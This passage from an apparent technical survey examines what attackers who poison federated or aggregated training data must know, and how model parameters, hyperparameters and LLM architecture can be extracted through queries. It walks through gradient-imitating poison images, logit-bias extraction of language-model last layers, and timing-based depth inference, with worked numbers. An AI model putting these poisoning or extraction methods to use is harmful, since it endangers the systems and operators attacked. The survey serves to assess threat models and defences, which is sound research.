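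A small example shows what an attacker who can send only data gives up. Take the model $f(x) = Gx$ with half the squared error, and suppose the server accepts only inputs and answers between 0 and 1. The attacker wants $G$ to rise, which takes a negative gradient. If they can send gradients, −1,000 will do, whatever $G$ is. With data, the gradient is $(Gx - y)x$:

| Actual value of $G$ | Gradient from $x = 1$, $y = 1$ | Gradient from $x = 0.25$, $y = 1$ |
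|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.22 |
| 2.0 | +1.0 | −0.125 |

When $G$ is 0.5, the best example is $x = 1$, $y = 1$. When $G$ is 2, that example pushes $G$ down, and the most the attacker can achieve is −0.125. The data poisoner has less power and also needs to know $G$ to push it in the right direction.

In the experiment, the data poisoner first calculates a harmful gradient, then adjusts the pixels of their images until the images produce a similar gradient. Both steps require the network's current parameters. A CIFAR10 image has only 3,072 values to adjust, far fewer than the network has parameters, so an exact match may not exist.

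The most effective harmful gradient came from an attack called Little is Enough, which shifts the average honest gradient by a multiple of its normal variation. With plain gradient descent and simple averaging, images that imitated this gradient made training diverge in three of four runs when they made up only 1% of the data. Bouaziz and colleagues describe this as the first data poisoning to reduce a neural network to random guessing. At 1%, images that imitated two other harmful gradients slowed training only slightly. Multi-krum also let through 92% of the images that imitated Little is Enough when 1% of the data were poisoned, but none of those that imitated a simple reversed gradient. At 5%, the Little is Enough attack greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

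The results were very different with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients. The table gives the best validation accuracy that the model reached in any epoch (one pass through the data) when Little is Enough arrived as gradients or as images:

| Share of malicious contributions | Sent as gradients | Sent as images | Epoch of the best result, images |
|---|---|---|---|
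| none | 67.1% | 67.1% | 4 |
| 1% | 10.2% | 66.3% | 6 |
| 5% | 10.3% | 66.3% | 7 |
| 10% | 10.1% | 65.7% | 10 |
| 20% | 10.2% | 62.1% | 22 |

Under Adam, the damage depended almost entirely on whether the attacker sent gradients or images. Both attackers knew the parameters, but the one who sent gradients stopped the model from learning anything, while the one who sent images mostly made training take longer. Longer training is a real problem for a large model, but a less serious one than the collapse that occurred with plain gradient descent.

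The images also did less damage when they had to stay close to real ones, as a human checker would presumably expect. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, was vulnerable too, but the attack needed more poisoned data and was far less successful.

These attackers know more than a contributor under data aggregation normally would. They have the exact parameters at every step and can add new images to every batch, while someone who extracts the model from a monthly release has one copy and has to guess the later parameters. Bouaziz and colleagues leave to future work how well the attack would do with a surrogate model, or with fewer chances to prepare new poison.

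## How assumed knowledge of model type and hyperparameters is justified

Bouaziz and colleagues assume that attackers know the training algorithm and the aggregation rule as well as the parameters. Many poisoning studies make a similar assumption, often in a single sentence. Knowing these details can matter as much as knowing the parameters. In the model-replacement example, an attacker who had the right parameters but believed the scaling factor was 20 when it was 10 pushed the model to 8 instead of 5.

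### Who has to know which setting

In federated learning the clients do the training, so the server has to send them instructions. Bi and colleagues describe a server that sends the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning rate along with the global model. The clients also need the architecture and the loss function, the formula that measures the model's error. They don't need information about what the server does with their updates.

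| Setting | Who has it in federated learning | Who has it under data aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | server and selected clients | server, and anyone who receives the model |
| Loss function, local learning rate, batch size, number of local steps | server and selected clients | server |
| Server learning rate, aggregation rule, trimming fraction, clipping bound on updates | server | no equivalent |
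| Threshold for rejecting suspicious contributions | server | server |

A setting can move from the server to the clients. If secure aggregation hides individual updates, the server can't clip the long ones, so the clients have to do it and therefore know the clipping bound.

Bi and colleagues' attacker fits this division because it knows the global model but not the aggregation rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues' data poisoner doesn't fit, because it knows the rule but may not know the architecture. Assuming that an attacker knows the rule needs a separate justification, since federated learning doesn't reveal the rule to anyone outside the server.

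### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key remains secret. A design is likely to leak because many people know it, and replacing it is expensive, whereas a key is short, known to few people and quick to change.

Shejwalkar and colleagues appeal to this principle, which they call "Kirchoff's law", when they assume that the attacker knows the limit in norm-bounding, the defence that shortens long updates. Their attacker scales the malicious update to exactly that limit. An attacker who didn't know the limit could do almost as well by sending a much larger update in the same direction. If the limit is 5 and the update's size is 1,000, the server shortens it to 5.

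Knowing the limit matters more if the server rejects long updates instead of shortening them. If the limit is 5, an attacker who guesses 6 has no effect, and one who guesses 3 has 60% of the maximum effect.

The principle is hard to apply to machine learning because a learning system has no obvious key. If the parameters count as part of the design, every study should assume that the adversary knows them, even when the model has never left the operator's server. The parameters could instead be treated as the key, but the operator can't change them without retraining, and in federated learning every selected client receives them.

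A rejection threshold could serve as a secret key if the server drew a new one each round. Suppose the server picks a limit at random between 3 and 6 and rejects any longer update. An attacker who knows this procedure, but not the limit drawn, does best by always sending an update of length 3. An attacker who knew each limit in advance would send updates of length 4.5 on average, so keeping the limit secret reduces the average length of the attacker's updates by a third. But the server also rejects some honest updates when it draws a low limit.

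Kerckhoffs's principle, which is advice for designers, is a good reason to test a defence against an attacker who knows the aggregation rule and any fixed thresholds. This applies to federated learning and to the filters an operator uses under data aggregation. The principle is not evidence that attackers have this knowledge, so it can't support a claim that a particular service is in danger.

### Inspecting the client

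With enough effort, an attacker who owns a phone can read whatever its training software reads, including the architecture and the local training settings. Tracking the parameters as they change takes many phones, but if the settings stay the same for weeks, the attacker can read them once on a single phone. The attacker could then poison data on other phones without breaking into them, knowing the model type but not the current parameters.

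Shejwalkar and colleagues object that the settings change, so the attacker may have to pay skilled engineers to reverse-engineer frequently shifting training tasks. They argue that such a team could make money more directly by stealing login details, committing advertising fraud or spreading ransomware. An insider at the app's developer would have easier access, but could probably control the training server too, and would then no longer be an ordinary malicious client.

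This is a good reason not to assume that many attackers will make the effort, but it is weaker evidence that they can't, especially if they need only the architecture, which an operator presumably changes less often than the task.

Keeping a model inside protected hardware may not hide its architecture. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes an earlier attack that records how much memory a device uses while it runs a language model. A classifier trained on recordings from known models then predicts the unknown model's family, without the attacker reading any weights.

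A federated client can inspect everything the server sends it, which justifies assuming that an adversarial client knows this information, but it can't inspect settings that stay on the server. Under data aggregation, an adversary can inspect the model only if the operator distributes it, and even then a finished model normally doesn't contain the learning rate or batch size used to train it.

### Standard and published designs

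An attacker may be able to guess a common design without inspecting anything. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, plain averaging was the only aggregation rule that federated applications used in practice in 2021. That is a better justification than Kerckhoffs's principle for their assumption that the attacker knows the rule. However, an attacker who assumes the usual rule will be wrong about any operator that has installed a defence.

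The argument often holds for a model's type under data aggregation as well. *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (Wang and Gong, 2018) notes that Amazon's and Microsoft's machine-learning services told customers which learning algorithm they used. However, the services chose the hyperparameters by proprietary methods and did not disclose them.

Developers of large language models have published less. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) quotes the technical reports for GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, which both omit the architecture. An attacker can still guess the architecture from open models. For example, the first LLaMA models came in only four widths (the number of values passed from layer to layer): 4,096, 5,120, 6,656 and 8,192. There is no such short list for a learning-rate schedule or a detection threshold.

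A study that assumes the adversary knows the model type and hyperparameters because they are published or left at their defaults should cite the publication or the default setting. An adversary may safely guess that a simple spam filter uses logistic regression, but the assumption that it knows the learning rate is 0.01 needs a source. An operator that keeps retraining its model may also have changed a setting since publishing it.

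### Extracting a model with queries

A weak adversary can sometimes calculate what the operator hasn't published. Logistic regression is the easiest case. It multiplies each of $d$ features by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$, and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

The attacker can undo the conversion by taking the log-odds of the score:

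$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

Each query now gives one linear equation, and the model has $d + 1$ unknown numbers. As *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) explains, $d + 1$ random queries will very probably determine all of them. Take a spam filter that counts two words, "free" and "winner":

| Message | Score | Log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0.119 | −2 | $\beta = -2$ |
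| "free" once | 0.500 | 0 | weight of "free" = 2 |
| "winner" once | 0.269 | −1 | weight of "winner" = 1 |

After three queries, a weak adversary has all the parameters, which makes it a strong one. But the calculation assumes the attacker already knows that the filter is a logistic regression and how it turns a message into features. The attacker can check these assumptions with one more query, since a message containing both words should score 0.731. Any other score means that the model type or the features are wrong, but it doesn't show what the right ones are.

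The scores also have to be precise. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), which demonstrated such attacks on services run by BigML and Amazon, suggests returning less information as the most obvious defence. Rounding scores to two decimals has little effect in the middle of the range, where changing 0.269 to 0.27 shifts the log-odds by less than 0.01. It has a larger effect near the ends, where a rounded score of 0.99 could come from log-odds anywhere between 4.2 and 5.3.

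If the filter returns only labels, the attacker can't learn the overall scale of the parameters. Doubling all three, to 4, 2 and −4, leaves every label unchanged but changes how the filter learns. Suppose the attacker submits a message with both words and marks it as legitimate. The original filter gives it a spam score of 0.73 and the doubled one 0.88, so the same poison causes a larger correction in the doubled filter.

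### Recovering a hyperparameter

Studies that assume knowledge of hyperparameters can point to a method for stealing them, devised by Wang and Gong. It works for learners that minimise an error plus a penalty on large weights. In ridge regression, a form of linear regression, they minimise

$$\lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $X$ holds the training inputs, one example per row, and $y$ the answers. The hyperparameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

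$$-2X^\top(y - Xw) + 2\lambda w = 0$$

Multiplying by $w^\top$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{w^\top X^\top (y - Xw)}{w^\top w}$$

Suppose the training inputs are 1 and 2, the targets are 2 and 3, and the learned weight is 4/3. The model's errors are then 2/3 and 1/3. Multiplying each error by its input and adding the products gives 4/3, and dividing that sum by the weight gives $\lambda = 1$.

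The method depends heavily on what the attacker already has:

| What the attacker has | Estimate of $\lambda$ |
|---|---|
| Both examples and the exact weight, 1.333 | 1.00 |
| Both examples and a weight of 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Only the first example and the exact weight | 0.50 |

A 2.5% error in the weight produces a 15% error in $\lambda$, and the estimate halves when half of the data is missing. With complete data, Wang and Gong's method had a relative error below one in 10,000 for several regression methods.

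The hyperparameter-stealing attack was designed for a different attacker, a customer who uploads their own dataset to a machine-learning service. The customer has the service train on a small sample, steals the hyperparameter it chose, and reuses it on the full dataset to avoid paying for another expensive search. This customer has all the training data, whereas a poisoner under data aggregation or a federated client has only their own contribution. The attacker must also know the learning algorithm, but doesn't need the model parameters in advance because they can first extract them with queries.

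The method recovers only the weights of such penalties. It can't recover the learning rate, because the position of the minimum doesn't depend on the size of the steps taken to reach it. Wang and Gong leave network architecture, dropout rate (how often training switches units off at random) and batch size to future work.

It also needs a model at or very near its minimum, and an online model that keeps following new data may never settle at one. Citing this paper therefore does little to justify assuming such knowledge for a poisoner who sees only the model's outputs.

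A strong adversary can also calculate the learning rate from the change in a parameter and its gradient. If a parameter moves from 2.00 to 1.98 in one step and the gradient was 2, the learning rate is 0.01. The attacker needs the data used in that step to calculate the gradient, and under data aggregation most of that data belongs to other people. A federated client doesn't need this calculation because the server has already sent it the local learning rate.

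### Extracting parts of language models

Carlini and colleagues were the first to extract exact information about the weights of large commercial language models. In its last step, such a model multiplies a list of $h$ internal values by a matrix to produce a score for every token (word or fragment) in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than $h$, but the scores can vary in only $h$ independent ways because they are all computed from the same $h$ values.

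For example, a model with three tokens and one internal value might give scores of (2, 4, 6) for one prompt and (1, 2, 3) for another. Every list of scores is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), which reveals that $h = 1$. For a real model, the attacker collects more than $h$ complete lists of scores and counts how many are linearly independent.

Commercial services didn't return complete lists. Some did let users make chosen tokens more likely, a feature called logit bias, and showed the probabilities of the top few. By promoting a few tokens at a time, Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the whole list. With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models:

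- For under $20, they recovered the entire last layer of two old models, ada and babbage, and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048.
- They found the exact widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200 and $800. They estimated that the last layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000 but did not extract them.

Even for the layers it recovers, the attacker gets the original matrix multiplied by an unknown $h \times h$ matrix, because other weights in the model can compensate for the difference. For the same reason, queries can't separate $a$ from $b$ in the model with output $abx$.

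The last layer also holds only a small share of the model's weights. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, about 131 million, or roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the next layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer deeper and finds that the queries can reveal a bottleneck there, but again only its size and not its weights.

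OpenAI and Google changed their services after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked what an attacker can still learn if the service reveals only the probability of the token it produces. They sent strange mixtures of characters, which make the model's next token hard to predict, and repeated each prompt up to a million times until they had the probabilities of the same tokens under many prompts. They estimated the model's width from these probabilities. To estimate the depth (the number of layers), they measured how long the model takes to start answering long prompts, which grows with depth and width.

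On 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the width estimates were off by 23% on average. They were exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. For models with more than three billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53% on average, so a model with 32 layers could appear to have 15 or 49.

The attack typically takes around 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. Ellis and colleagues have not tested it on a commercial service, where varying hardware would make the timing harder to interpret.

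They describe the single probability as typical of current services. However, *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) says that services commonly return up to 20 token probabilities, so what an attacker can extract may depend on the provider. Neither the 2024 attack nor the 2026 one recovers a training hyperparameter such as the learning rate, the batch size or a filter's threshold.

### Extracting a model that keeps changing

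All these methods assume that the model stays the same while the attacker queries it. Suppose the operator updates the small spam filter after the attacker's first query, raising its constant from −2 to −1.8 and leaving the weights at 2 and 1. The attacker then measures log-odds of −2, 0.2 and −0.8, and concludes that the weights are 2.2 and 1.2 and the constant is −2. Those parameters fit all three measurements but match neither version of the filter.

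The attacker therefore has to finish extraction within a round and repeat it when they need the new parameters. This is often practical for a logistic regression but may not be for a large language model. Composer's training cycle takes about five hours, so an attacker who needed to send 400 billion tokens in one cycle would have to send about 22 million a second.

The model's width and depth usually stay the same between rounds, so an attacker who learns them can keep using them. However, the queries used to infer them must all reach the same version of the model. If half of the answers come from one version's last layer and half from another's, the answers can span up to $2h$ dimensions, where $h$ is the true width, and the model may look twice as wide as it is.

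A federated client learns little from extracting the model through queries, because the server already supplies the parameters and architecture, and extraction attacks don't reveal the server's own settings. Under data aggregation, these attacks justify assuming that the adversary knows the parameters if the model is simple, its type is known and it returns precise scores. For a neural network behind a query interface, they currently justify assuming that the adversary knows its rough size at most.

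### Relying on a surrogate model

An attacker may not need exact knowledge if they can train a surrogate model, design the attack against it and rely on the attack carrying over to the global model. *Evaluating the Vulnerabilities in ML systems in terms of adversarial attacks* (2023) claims that a surrogate makes the distinction between full knowledge and black-box access "far less relevant".

Much of the support for this claim comes from evasion, where the attacker alters an input to fool a trained model. Wang and Gong, for example, note that an input designed to fool one model is highly likely to fool others. But a surrogate used for evasion only has to imitate the target's outputs, while a poisoner's surrogate must also predict how the target will change during training.

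Even a perfect imitation of a model can respond differently to poison. For example, every evasion attack on one version of the model $abx$ works on the other, but the same poison affects them differently.

There is little direct evidence on how wrongly guessing the model affects poisoning, beyond the test by Shejwalkar and colleagues in which label flipping did less damage when the surrogate had the wrong architecture. The surrogate and the true model were both small convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, so a worse guess might have weakened the attack more.

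However, this attack needs little from the surrogate, which only has to pick the least likely of 62 labels for each example. Attacks that depend on exact gradients are probably more sensitive to wrong assumptions, as in the PACOL example, where a bad guess at the parameter reversed the poison's effect.

A malicious federated client has little need for a surrogate model because it receives the real one. An attacker who can only corrupt the data on a phone may need a surrogate, as may most attackers under data aggregation. Assuming that these attackers have one is reasonable, but a study should measure how much less effective the attack is with the surrogate than with the real model. An experiment that gives the surrogate the same architecture and training data as the global model gives the attacker most of the knowledge that the surrogate is supposed to replace.

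### Assuming the worst

Researchers who design defences have a good reason to assume that attackers know a lot. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) studied evasion defences that made useful gradients hard to find. These defences resisted the standard attacks, but new attacks designed around this obstacle got past seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year. The paper argues that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. A defence that works only because attackers lack some knowledge may fail once they gain it.

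Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from industry and academia made the opposing case in the 2023 paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Apruzzese's group could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that network intrusion detectors don't answer queries from outsiders, and that changing the traffic blindly, without knowledge of the model, is more practical. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real attacks and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, so it was unclear who would want to carry out such attacks maliciously.

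This work is mostly about evasion, but the known cases of poisoning fit the same pattern. The people who corrupted Tay and those who tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter sent large numbers of messages, and nothing in the accounts suggests that they calculated gradients. Still, the absence of known cases is weak evidence that no attacker calculates gradients, because an operator who sees malicious contributions usually can't tell how they were designed.

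An attacker without gradients may still be able to do harm. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers one who makes random changes to a file and keeps the most successful ones. It assumes that this attacker otherwise follows the same strategy as one with gradients. If so, gradients mainly reduce the number of attempts needed, and a defence that withstands an attacker with gradients should also withstand one without them, given the same number of attempts.

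The appropriate assumption depends on what the study claims. Assuming that the attacker knows more makes a claim that a defence is secure more convincing, because the test is harder, but it weakens a claim that an attack threatens real services.

An operator also has to consider how much accuracy a defence loses when nobody attacks. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR10, with 1,000 clients whose data differ, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, as did norm-bounding and the trimmed mean. Multi-krum reached 86.2% and the median 84.2%, but Krum reached only 46.9%. An operator can therefore use norm-bounding to prepare for an unlikely attacker with almost no loss of accuracy, but would want good evidence that such attackers exist before giving up about 40 points for Krum.

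### What a paper should state

"The attacker knows the hyperparameters" is too vague to assess. A paper that makes such an assumption should state:

1. which settings the attacker knows, listed separately;
2. how the attacker learns each one, for instance from the client software, a named publication or a certain number of queries;
3. what the attacker needs for that, including any training data, and whether the information is still current when they use it;
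4. whether the assumption is meant to test a defence or to describe a likely attacker;
5. how the result changes if the attacker guesses wrong.

A paper that assumes the attacker knows the norm-bounding limit could say that the limit stays on the server, that it makes this assumption to test the defence, and that overestimating the limit would not weaken the attack.
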